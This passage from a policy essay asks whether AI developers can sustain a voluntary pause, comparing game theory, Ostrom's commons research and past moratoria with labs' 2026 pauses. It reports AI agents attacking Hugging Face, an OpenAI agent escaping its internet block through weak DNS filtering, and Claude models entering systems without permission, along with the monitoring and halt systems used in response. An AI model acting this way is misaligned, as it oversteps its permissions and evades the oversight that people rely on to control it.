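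In the model, a disaster harms only the developer who took the risk. If it harmed everyone, a careful company would gain much less from its own care, and each developer's interests would conflict with the group's in more races.

### Communities that govern themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom won the Nobel prize in economics for work on communities that share fisheries, forests or water. Many economists had assumed that without state control or private ownership, such communities would ruin what they shared. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2010) describes many that had neither and lasted for generations. Ostrom identified eight conditions that the lasting systems tended to meet, and two-thirds of more than 100 later studies supported them. A pause in frontier AI development would meet some of these conditions.

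1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. The leading AI developers are easy to name, but anyone with enough chips and talent can join them. A village can see a stranger's boat on its lake more easily than a company can see a new rival's training run.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who gain more pay more. A pause costs most to whichever company is in the middle of a training run or about to overtake the others, and that company may not gain most from it.
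3. The people affected help to make the rules. The companies could write their own, but the public would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe and would have no seat at the table. Fishers who empty a lake mainly hurt themselves.
4. The users, or people answerable to them, do the monitoring. An auditor whom all the companies had hired would meet this condition, if the auditor could see enough.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences. The AI companies' natural penalty is to start training again, which ends the pause for everybody. They would need to invent smaller ones, such as partial loss of a deposit.
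6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. No such forum exists for AI companies, though they could appoint an arbitrator.
7. The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules. For AI companies this depends on competition law.
8. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, each layer of rules fits inside another. A pact between American companies would have to fit into some arrangement that included Chinese ones.

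Of Elinor Ostrom's eight design principles for governing shared resources, AI companies could probably arrange monitoring, graduated sanctions and dispute resolution by contract. Recognition of the right to organize is up to governments, so even the self-governing communities Ostrom studied needed the state to leave them alone. Clear boundaries and nested layers of governance are the hardest to arrange, because they concern developers who never agreed to the pause.

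On the fifth condition, Ostrom found no case in which users relied on a grim trigger. Communities that last for generations do not threaten to destroy the fishery because somebody took a few extra fish. The simple repeated game is therefore a poor guide to how people keep agreements, and it may underestimate their ability to do so, since they have subtler methods.

Her experiments support this. Groups of eight students could invest in a shared resource that yielded less as they overused it. When they could not talk, they overused it even more than game theory predicted. Talking face to face helped a great deal, even though nobody could enforce a promise. Groups that talked and then chose to adopt their own system of fines did best, earning 90% of the possible maximum. In a related experiment in Colombia, villagers under a rule imposed from outside, with a 1-in-16 chance of inspection each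 round, took more than villagers who had no rule but could talk. The Nobel prize's summary of her work, *Popular information*, concludes that insiders usually monitor and enforce rules better than outsiders do. A government that imposed a pause with weak inspections might do worse than the companies would alone.

But groups do not reliably create penalties when they can. In the experiment in *Learning from regulatory failure*, 96% of groups agreed on a way to conserve a shared resource, but only a third set up any enforcement system. More than half decided against penalties. The groups with enforcement cooperated better, and those that coordinated their penalties did best. AI companies left to themselves may likewise find it easy to agree on a pause but fail to set up the enforcement that would make it last.

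A larger reason for caution about applying Ostrom's work to AI is that her communities developed their rules over decades, often after bad seasons, and no fisher could gain permanent control of the lake by cheating for a few months. If frontier AI gives one company a decisive advantage, or if the first failure is a catastrophe, the companies will have neither the time to learn from their mistakes nor the low stakes that protected her communities.

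### Governments have no enforcer either

No one can fine a government the way a government can fine a company in its own country. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that because a treaty has no third party to enforce it, it must be self-enforcing, meaning that each country must find it worthwhile to join and comply given what the others will do if it does not. A pause between the United States and China would have to meet this condition, as would a pause between two labs.

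States can also withdraw from a treaty by giving proper notice, after which they no longer have to comply, so a penalty for cheating achieves little without a penalty for staying out. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty must enforce both participation and compliance. He criticises the negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol for setting emission targets before asking what they could enforce. People who argue over the exact size of a permitted training run may be making the same mistake.

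Harsh penalties are often not credible, because they also hurt the countries that impose them. If one country breaks a pause and the other responds by racing for ever, each gets 1 a month. Each could get 3 if they forgave the breach and resumed the pause, so a country that expects this will not fear the threat.

Two players can avoid this problem. The cheat pauses alone for one month while the other side trains, and then both pause again. The injured side earns 4 that month, so it has no reason to forgive early. The cheat earns nothing but accepts this to get the pause back. With the payoffs in the first table, this works whenever *d* is at least 1/3, just like the grim trigger. But Barrett warns that with three or more players who can renegotiate, there may be no self-enforcing treaty that can secure full cooperation. He had already found in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*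 (1994) that such treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource.

His example of a treaty that worked is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, whose members threatened to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. The threat was credible because members feared that production would otherwise move to those countries. Scher and colleagues propose cutting off the supply of AI chips to countries outside a pause, which would follow the same logic. This would work best against countries that cannot make their own chips.

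Barrett also finds that cooperation is often hardest where it would bring the largest gains, because the temptation to free-ride is greatest there and only severe penalties can deter it. A long pause in AI development is probably such a case. Involving governments can reduce the number of parties that have to trust one another, though it does not remove this difficulty. Without governments, half a dozen or more companies would have to trust one another. If two governments could each control their own companies, the situation would be closer to a two-player game, in which a treaty has the best chance of enforcing itself.

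## What earlier moratoria in other fields show

Scientists, companies and governments have all at some point agreed to stop work they wanted to continue, sometimes when nobody could force them to. Pichai praised one example, the Asilomar conference, in the same interview where he said a pause needed governments.

### Nuclear testing, 1958 to 1961

By 1958 three countries had tested nuclear weapons, and fallout had made the tests unpopular. The Soviet Union had just finished a large series of tests when it announced in March that it would stop. The United States and Britain still had tests to finish, so they continued through the summer and offered to stop on 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva. The Soviet Union set off two more bombs in the first days of November. After that, none of the three tested a bomb for almost three years.

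Each government announced its own halt to nuclear testing, and no treaty bound them to it. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume but would give notice first. Each side monitored the other with seismometers and aircraft that collected radioactive dust. The main penalty for a breach was that the others would start testing too.

France never joined the moratorium on nuclear tests, and it tested its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing. It tested a bomb two days later and more than 50 by early November, including the largest ever exploded. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet scientists must have started while the moratorium was still in force. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but did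 not begin a comparable series in the atmosphere until April 1962. President Kennedy complained that a free society cannot keep its best scientists preparing for experiments that may never happen.

American scientists had meanwhile taken advantage of the vague meaning of "test". With Eisenhower's approval, the Los Alamos laboratory ran about 35 experiments, each with a nuclear yield of less than a pound of TNT, on the view that these did not count as tests.

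Negotiators still wanted to ban all tests, but seismometers could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered no more than three. The treaty they signed in August 1963 therefore banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect cheating from outside the other's borders. The three governments largely kept to it but continued testing underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before.

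Only governments took part in this moratorium, so it is not evidence against Pichai's claim. But it shows that government involvement guarantees little. The halt collapsed when one government saw an advantage in ending it, and the ban that lasted did not cover activity the other governments could not detect.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes into the bacteria from a monkey virus that could make human cells in a dish cancerous, but he called off the experiment after colleagues objected.

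The technique soon became much easier, and in July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would use DNA from animal viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee on the risks and write guidelines.

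Many scientists protested the halt on recombinant DNA experiments. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* and Berg's *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) both report that everyone observed it anyway. But nobody was inspecting laboratories, so a secret experiment could have escaped notice.

The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975, 133 molecular biologists from the United States and abroad met at Asilomar, along with journalists and lawyers, to decide whether to end it. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) describes how they got past an all-or-nothing argument by grading experiments by risk and matching each grade to a level of containment. Most work could then restart under strict precautions, while the most dangerous experiments stayed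 off limits. The NIH issued similar guidelines in 1976.

Public funders had a lot of influence over the scientists at Asilomar, though *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) notes that people still hold up the meeting as a model of scientific self-regulation. The NIH paid for the vast majority of American projects and could withhold its support. In Britain, the Medical Research Council essentially banned the experiments listed in the 1974 letter that called for the moratorium. Some of those at Asilomar also feared that governments would ban the research if scientists did not appear to take the hazards seriously. Congress considered several bills, but none became law.

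Scientists also had a reason to comply that had nothing to do with the state. They earn credit by publishing, and nobody could publish a forbidden experiment without admitting to it, so they had little to gain from cheating in secret. Suppliers helped too. Peterson reports that one company shipped its enzymes with a notice that buyers must not use them for the forbidden experiments. A chip maker could attach a similar condition to its sales during an AI pause.

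The rules came under more strain once researchers were close to a valuable product. In early 1977 researchers in San Francisco, who were racing a team at Harvard to clone the gene for insulin, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material, but the public did not hear of the breach for months. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the required approval, and the NIH took away some of his grants.

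The 1974 halt on some recombinant DNA experiments is moderate evidence against Pichai's view that a pause needs governments. American scientists proposed it and kept to it without an official order, but they knew that the government funded their work. Paul Berg, who led the call for the halt, doubted that the Asilomar model would succeed with issues "beset with economic self-interest".

### Bird flu research, 2012 and 2014

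In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, promised a 60-day pause on any work that might make the virus spread more easily among mammals.

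Sixty days was far too short for governments to agree on safety rules, so the researchers extended the pause until January 2013. When it ended, those who worked in the United States or with American funding agreed to wait for the US government to set its conditions, which it did the following month. Nobody inspected their laboratories, but there is no known case of anyone breaking the pause. The field was small, and its members knew one another's work. Fouchier and Kawaoka, who led the field, had also finished their main experiments before the pause began and published them while it lasted, so they gave up less than a late starter would have.

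The US government began the second pause in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at its laboratories. The White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. The NIH found 21 affected projects and later exempted ten. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government adopted a new procedure for reviewing such research.

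This pause lasted about three times as long as the scientists' own and covered more viruses, and it did not depend on the researchers agreeing with it. But the government could enforce it only by withholding money, so laboratories with private or foreign funding could continue.

The 2012 pause is slight evidence against Pichai's view, because a few dozen rival researchers stopped work without being ordered to and did not resume for a year. But the NIH had funded both experiments that caused the alarm, and many of the researchers would not restart until governments had acted. Frontier AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so a government could not stop them by cutting off grants.

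### Editing human embryos

The gene-editing tool CRISPR made it fairly easy to alter the DNA of an embryo, and any child born from that embryo could pass the change on. In March 2015 a group of scientists that included Berg published a call for restraint in *Science*. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st “Asilomar Moment”* compared their appeal with the events of 1974. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to create children from edited embryos until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. But nobody had signed an agreement or had the job of watching for violations.

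In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans. Some objected in private, but none warned the public. Chinese guidelines had forbidden such experiments since 2003 but set no serious penalty. In December 2019 a Chinese court found that He had forged ethical approvals. It sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. China then made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

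Pichai could fairly cite this case. Most researchers held back, but one who disagreed was enough to defeat the moratorium's purpose, and only a state could imprison him. However, the scientists had issued appeals without making a pact, so the case is weak evidence about how a contract with auditors and deposits would work. China's unenforced guidelines also failed to stop him.

The restraint that remains may soon be harder to maintain. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million for research on embryo editing, and several professional societies called for a ten-year moratorium on using it to create children.

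### The Amazon Soy Moratorium, 2006 to 2026

In 2006 Greenpeace published a report linking three American grain traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to the clearing of the Amazon. Rausch recounts in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium* how companies that sold soy-fed chicken in Europe then demanded that the traders act. By July two trade associations, whose members bought about 90% of the soy grown in the Amazon, had agreed not to buy any from newly cleared land. They later set July 2008 as the cut-off date for clearing. The pact was to last two years, but the traders kept renewing it and in 2016 made it indefinite. According to PYMNTS, 30 large exporters were involved.

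Satellites made the pact practical. The Brazilian government already used them to map deforestation every year. A working group of traders, environmental organisations and government agencies compared those maps with maps of soy fields, and used a public register of rural properties to find out whose land was involved. It then gave the traders a list of farms to avoid. In the 2018–19 season the monitoring covered 98% of the Amazon's soy area, and less than 2% of the crop area was in violation. Satellite monitoring could detect forest clearing but not secret purchases by traders from the farmers responsible. The usual penalty applied to the offending farm, so a violation did not end the whole pact. Ostrom found that lasting agreements tend to have such limited penalties.

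Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon was already falling when the soy pact began in 2006, partly because the government had tightened its own controls. To separate the two effects, Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, combined three comparisons: before and after 2006, land suitable and unsuitable for soy, and the Amazon and the neighbouring Cerrado savanna, which the pact did not cover. They estimate that in its first decade the pact cut deforestation on soy-suitable land by 35% (±16 percentage points), saving about 18,000 (±9,000) square kilometres of forest.

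Heilmayr and colleagues also tested how much the pact depended on public records, using data from Mato Grosso, Brazil's main soy state. Where farms were both monitored by the working group and listed on the public register, the share of forest lost each year fell by about 1.5 percentage points. The pact had no detectable effect where farms were neither monitored nor registered, and registration had no detectable effect outside the area the pact covered. The traders' boycott therefore needed information that the state had largely collected for its own purposes.

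The boycott also cost the traders less than it might seem, because farmers had cleared so much land before 2008 that the Amazon's soy area more than tripled under the pact. But farmers resented the pact because the traders would not buy soy grown on newly cleared land, even though Brazilian law lets farmers clear up to 20% of their land in the Amazon. In 2024 Mato Grosso passed a law, in force from 2026, that took tax breaks away from companies that stayed in the pact. Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's agribusiness giants quit soy moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026) describes the law as part of growing pressure from farming interests. Other states passed similar laws.

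Brazil's competition authority, CADE, was investigating the traders as a possible cartel. Mongabay's *Brazilian court restores Amazon soy moratorium for now* (2025) traces the case to the soy growers' lobby, Aprosoja, while Brasil de Fato traces it to Congress's lower-house agriculture committee. In August 2025 a CADE official gave the traders ten days to suspend the pact or face fines, objecting that they shared commercially sensitive information, according to The Cattle Site's *Brazil judge blocks suspension of Amazon soy pact*. A week later a judge overruled the official, calling the order "disproportionate and premature" (Malay Mail, 2025). CADE's board then let the pact continue until the end of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Brazil Regulator Agrees to Keep Amazon Soy Ban Through 2025* (2025).

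The tax laws took effect in January 2026, and the main traders' association, Abiove, withdrew from the soy moratorium within days. In NewsNation's *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land*, an environment ministry official said the pact was over and likened it to a marriage that one spouse had left. By July the pact's website listed no companies, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026).

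In August the Supreme Court ruled that the pact was constitutional, but it also upheld state laws that deny tax breaks to the pact's members. Abiove now referred to the pact in the past tense, according to ABC News' *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium* (2026). CADE closed its investigation nine days after the ruling, according to MLex's *Brazil's CADE closes Soy Moratorium cartel probe after Supreme Court ruling* (2026).

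Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received inside and outside the area the pact covered, which suggests that the traders were not fixing prices. They expect the end of the pact to cause about 1.4 million hectares of extra deforestation over ten years, give or take 0.67 million. Two of the researchers work for Greenpeace and WWF, which supported the pact in the court case. Bouças (2026), in *End of soy moratorium could add 1.4m hectares to Amazon deforestation*, quotes the growers' reply that official deforestation alerts fell by 37.5% between August 2025 and May 2026. That period includes only about five months after the traders left the pact, and government enforcement also affects the figures, so it is too early to say who is right.

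The soy pact is the strongest counterexample to Pichai's view, because rival companies kept a costly promise for almost twenty years with no law requiring it. Public data from the state's satellite programme helped them, but the state had not set up the programme to police their agreement. The way the pact ended supports a weaker version of his claim, that companies cannot keep an agreement for long if governments penalise them for it. De Oliveira, Fearnside and Börner (2026) complain in *Reviver a Moratória da Soja* that CADE's action wrongly implies that only the state is responsible for protecting the environment.

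### How close these cases are to frontier AI

| Moratorium | Number of actors | Commercial stakes | Visibility of cheating | Government role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear testing, 1958–61** | Three governments | Low, but military stakes were very high | High in the atmosphere, low underground | Made the promises and broke them |
| **Recombinant DNA, 1974–76** | More than a hundred leading scientists | Low at first | Low until publication | Paid for the research, then wrote guidelines |
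| **Bird flu, 2012–13** | 39 signatories | Low | Low until publication | Paid for key experiments and set terms for restarting |
| **US funding pause, 2014–17** | 21 projects | Low | Fairly high, because grant-holders report their work | Imposed the pause |
| **Embryo editing, since 2015** | Anyone with the skills and a willing clinic | Low, now rising | Low until a birth | Weak rules, then prison |
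| **Amazon soy, 2006–26** | About 30 large exporters | Moderate | High for cleared land | Supplied data, later penalised members |
| **A frontier AI pause** | Half a dozen or more companies, in at least two countries | Very high | Data centres are visible, but their use is not | Undecided |

The soy traders resemble AI companies most closely, since they were large, competing firms and few enough to negotiate. But a trader that cheated gained only some extra soy, while an AI company that cheated might gain a lasting lead. The traders could also keep expanding on old farmland, whereas an AI company in a pause could sell its existing models but not replace them with better ones. The traders' customers wanted the pact, but most of an AI company's customers want a better model.

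AI companies are closer to the biologists, who also worked in secret. But a biologist gains little from a discovery until she publishes it, while an AI company can use a secret model immediately, including to build the next one. The restraint scientists showed in 1974 and 2012 is therefore a poor guide to what companies would do.

The halt in nuclear testing most closely resembles a possible AI pause between the United States and China. Both sides feared falling behind, a country outside the halt kept testing, and one side secretly prepared to resume. An AI developer could similarly prepare during a pause by stockpiling chips and planning its next training run. But nuclear tests were easier to detect than AI development, because a large explosion in the atmosphere leaves traces that other countries can pick up.

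Embryo editing is the case least like frontier AI development, because a small team can do it cheaply. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of chips, which for now keeps out lone researchers like He Jiankui. If the cost of training falls far enough, small teams will be able to defy a pause on AI too.

The two pauses that scientists organised themselves lasted seven months and a year. The six-month pause that Roose asked Pichai about would have been shorter than either, but the decades-long pause that Scher and colleagues have in mind would outlast even the soy pact. People tend to remember the moratoria that took effect, and competitors who discussed a halt and gave up may have left no record. The real success rate of voluntary pauses is therefore probably lower than these examples suggest.

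## What AI companies have done without being made to

If the labs had started the pause on the date of the 2023 letter, it would have ended that September, but no lab adopted it. On 10 May, Pichai told Google's developer conference that the company was training Gemini, its next big model. OpenAI came closest to complying. Altman said in April that it was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, which for a while kept OpenAI within the letter's terms. But OpenAI had only just finished GPT-4, so it gave up little by waiting, and Altman had not promised to wait.

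Elon Musk signed the letter while he was starting an AI company. He had registered X.AI in Nevada about two weeks before the letter's date, and the company released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. (Berkowitz overlooks the signature when he writes that Musk had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown.) Musk may have wanted everyone to stop and expected that nobody would. He also stood to gain from a pause, because it covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, and a company with no model could have spent the six months catching up.

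The episode provides little evidence about whether companies can coordinate, because an outside group asked them all to stop and there is no public record that they discussed it with one another.

### Promises to stop if safeguards fell behind

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and listed the precautions each level would need. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build stronger models faster than it could take those precautions. This commitment did not depend on what competitors did, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe.

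Competitors made similar promises. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability needs safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". Fortune (2026) also quotes OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. Google DeepMind's promise left the company more room to continue. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024, Google DeepMind wrote that if a model neared a dangerous capability before safeguards were ready, the company would either "put on hold further deployment or development" or take extra precautions.

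Governments had encouraged all this. In October 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* listed readiness to pause among its good practices. At a summit in Seoul the following May, 16 companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, so one company's halt would not have obliged any other to stop.

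The companies soon added exceptions in case competitors didn't follow similar rules. In October 2024 Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its conduct might depend on whether others adopted similar rules. In April OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

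On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with safety roadmaps, regular risk reports and commitments that depend more on what rivals do. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company's main justification was a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what every frontier developer does and a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. Anthropic reasoned that developers with weaker protections could then set the pace, according to *The Voluntary Brake*, a newsletter commentary.

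Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed", but only while it is ahead. It can resume once it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or once it is no longer ahead. That limits any delay to a few months, since American companies are rarely further apart. If two companies were level and both had adopted this policy, neither would have to stop.

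This revision is the best evidence for Pichai's view in the companies' own record. Anthropic had made the firmest promise to stop unilaterally, and it dropped that promise, citing competition. The promise may also have been about to become harder to keep, because that month Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

### Two partial pauses in the summer of 2026

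After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the American government to help build a mechanism for slowing frontier development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training in which a model improves through graded attempts at tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. The largest planned reinforcement learning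 run stayed on hold after the two weeks. Smaller training runs and tests continued, and customers could still use OpenAI's products.

OpenAI used the pause to isolate its research systems from the internet and extend its monitoring. It wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for the pause itself. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers, and that overhead continues now that training has restarted. OpenAI had brought in outside groups to study the Hugging Face incident, but it named no outsider who had confirmed that the training stopped.

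Astra also tested OpenAI's written promise. On 7 August the company decided that the model might be at the Critical level. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, confirmed the rating, the company's first Critical rating for any model. By the wording that Fortune quotes, OpenAI should have halted Astra's development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In mid-August it was still running the Astra training and tests that met its strictest security rules, and holding back many others until it could move them to safer systems. OpenAI could argue that it had specified the safeguards by then, but it had written the rule itself and was the only judge of whether it had complied.

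Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic later disclosed, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, that it had been pausing some work too. It had shut down its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise, for several weeks, and had suspended cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. It did this because of three incidents in which its Claude models got into real computer systems without permission, and a fourth that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had reported. By the end of August most of the reinforcement learning had resumed.

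The two pauses almost certainly overlapped, although neither company had publicly told the other it was stopping. Anthropic later gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wide access to staff and records for an initial eight weeks, but the agreement was for investigating the incidents, not checking the pause.

### OpenAI stops again in September

On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was learning to search for information got around the block on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. It exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that translates web names into numerical addresses. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) points out that the improvements OpenAI had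 made after the Hugging Face attack were not enough to prevent this.

This pause was shorter than the one in August but broader. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models and stopped letting them use tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). ChatGPT and the paid developer API kept working. The company resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). It abandoned the training run in which the agent had escaped, losing the work already done on it, and planned to start a new one.

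The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had endorsed a slower pace eight days before the escape, but there is no public sign that any of their companies stopped when OpenAI did. OpenAI also did not name anyone outside the company who could confirm that it had stopped.

*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Deciding when to give that order is harder than carrying it out. During the September pause, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI applied that rule strictly, a run would stay stopped until somebody had made the case for continuing, whereas in both 2026 pauses training had continued until something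 went wrong.

### Anthropic's delay, its 14-day wait and its staff

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model from November to January. Anthropic had decided, without any incident prompting it, that the next generation needed better alignment and better protection against theft than the company could yet provide. Its 2023 policy would have required a pause under a similar condition, but Anthropic had since dropped that commitment, so the delay was voluntary.

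Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next frontier Claude model but continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to recover "some (but far from all) of the delay", Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Existing Claude models stayed on sale. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. According to Rojas, the release pause was to last until Anthropic had improved the software that detects misuse.

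*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, Anthropic risked up to half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over China. The smaller experiments reduce the loss. It would also be smaller if Anthropic would have been delayed anyway, for example because its chips or data were not ready, but outsiders can't tell whether that was the case. The embedded evaluators who have begun work at Anthropic are better placed to check when the run starts.

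Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Share prices move for many reasons, but it would be hard to argue from this rise that pressure from investors rules out a six-week delay.

The 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve the next one is a much smaller sacrifice. It applies only to a model that "advances the frontier", as Lotz quotes the rule, and researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. The wait sets them back by less than three days if the new model would have made them 20% faster, and by a week if it would have doubled their speed. Anthropic itself decides which models count, and it can end the experiment at any time.

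Moving staff may set Anthropic back the most of the three measures. The company is transferring more than 100 technical employees from pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference (running the models) to alignment, security and related work. It had already moved dozens from the same teams indefinitely. The training run may start in January, but the teams that build more capable models will have fewer people then unless Anthropic replaces those who moved. Outsiders can't easily check the transfers either, because an employee can change teams and keep doing the same work.

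Altman and Brockman published their own essay that day but announced no new pause. By 5 December no competitor had copied Anthropic's delay, though five days is too short to judge Amodei's theory that good practices spread.

### New models after the endorsements

The companies kept releasing models after their chief executives endorsed a slower pace on 12 September. Rojas reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and that OpenAI and Google also kept up frequent updates. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November.

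None of these releases broke a promise. The executives had endorsed pacing only as a general aim, and had not endorsed a pause. Hassabis wrote that "the details need working through", and nobody had agreed on a speed. The companies had probably begun training many of these models before September. Counting releases is also a poor way to measure pace, because Anthropic's four could be four large advances or one advance sold in four sizes.

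A better measure would be how fast capabilities improve. ABC News notes that METR estimated in early November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate came too soon after the endorsements to show whether they had any effect. But at that rate, halving Anthropic's pace would only return it to about where it was in 2025.

That weekend, Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The decision gave up the money from a share sale, or at least postponed it, but did not commit OpenAI to train more slowly.

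### Separate pauses

None of the pauses in 2026 was coordinated. Each company stopped for its own reasons and set its own conditions for restarting. The two companies that paused in the summer disclosed it only when their pauses were largely over, too late for a rival to join.

| Pause | Stopped | Restarted | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, some reinforcement learning** | Summer 2026 | After two weeks, except the largest run | 18 August, after the two weeks |
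| **Anthropic, riskier environments** | Summer 2026 | Mostly by 31 August | 31 August |
| **OpenAI, most capable models** | September, after the escape on the 20th | 1 October | Stop on 25 September, restart on 23 October |
| **Anthropic, next pre-training run** | Due to start in November | January at the earliest | 30 November |

OpenAI was also slow to announce its restart after the September pause. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported the restart on 23 October, 22 days after training had resumed. A rival that had agreed to pause for as long as OpenAI did would have waited three weeks too long. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, such delays can be enough to make rivals race.

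The companies did influence one another. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs, and it found the three incidents that led to its summer pause. This resembles Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which one developer reports a dangerous result and the others then stop, but Anthropic stopped because it had found problems of its own, not because OpenAI's report obliged it to. Nolan reports that some people in the industry also credited the employees' letter, and she describes the two companies as competing to look more attentive to safety. Both were preparing to sell shares at the time, which gave them another reason to reassure the public.

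Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". In its August post, Anthropic similarly distinguished decisions inside one company from pacing across the field, which it said "requires coordination between government and industry", a position closer to Pichai's than to Sacks's.

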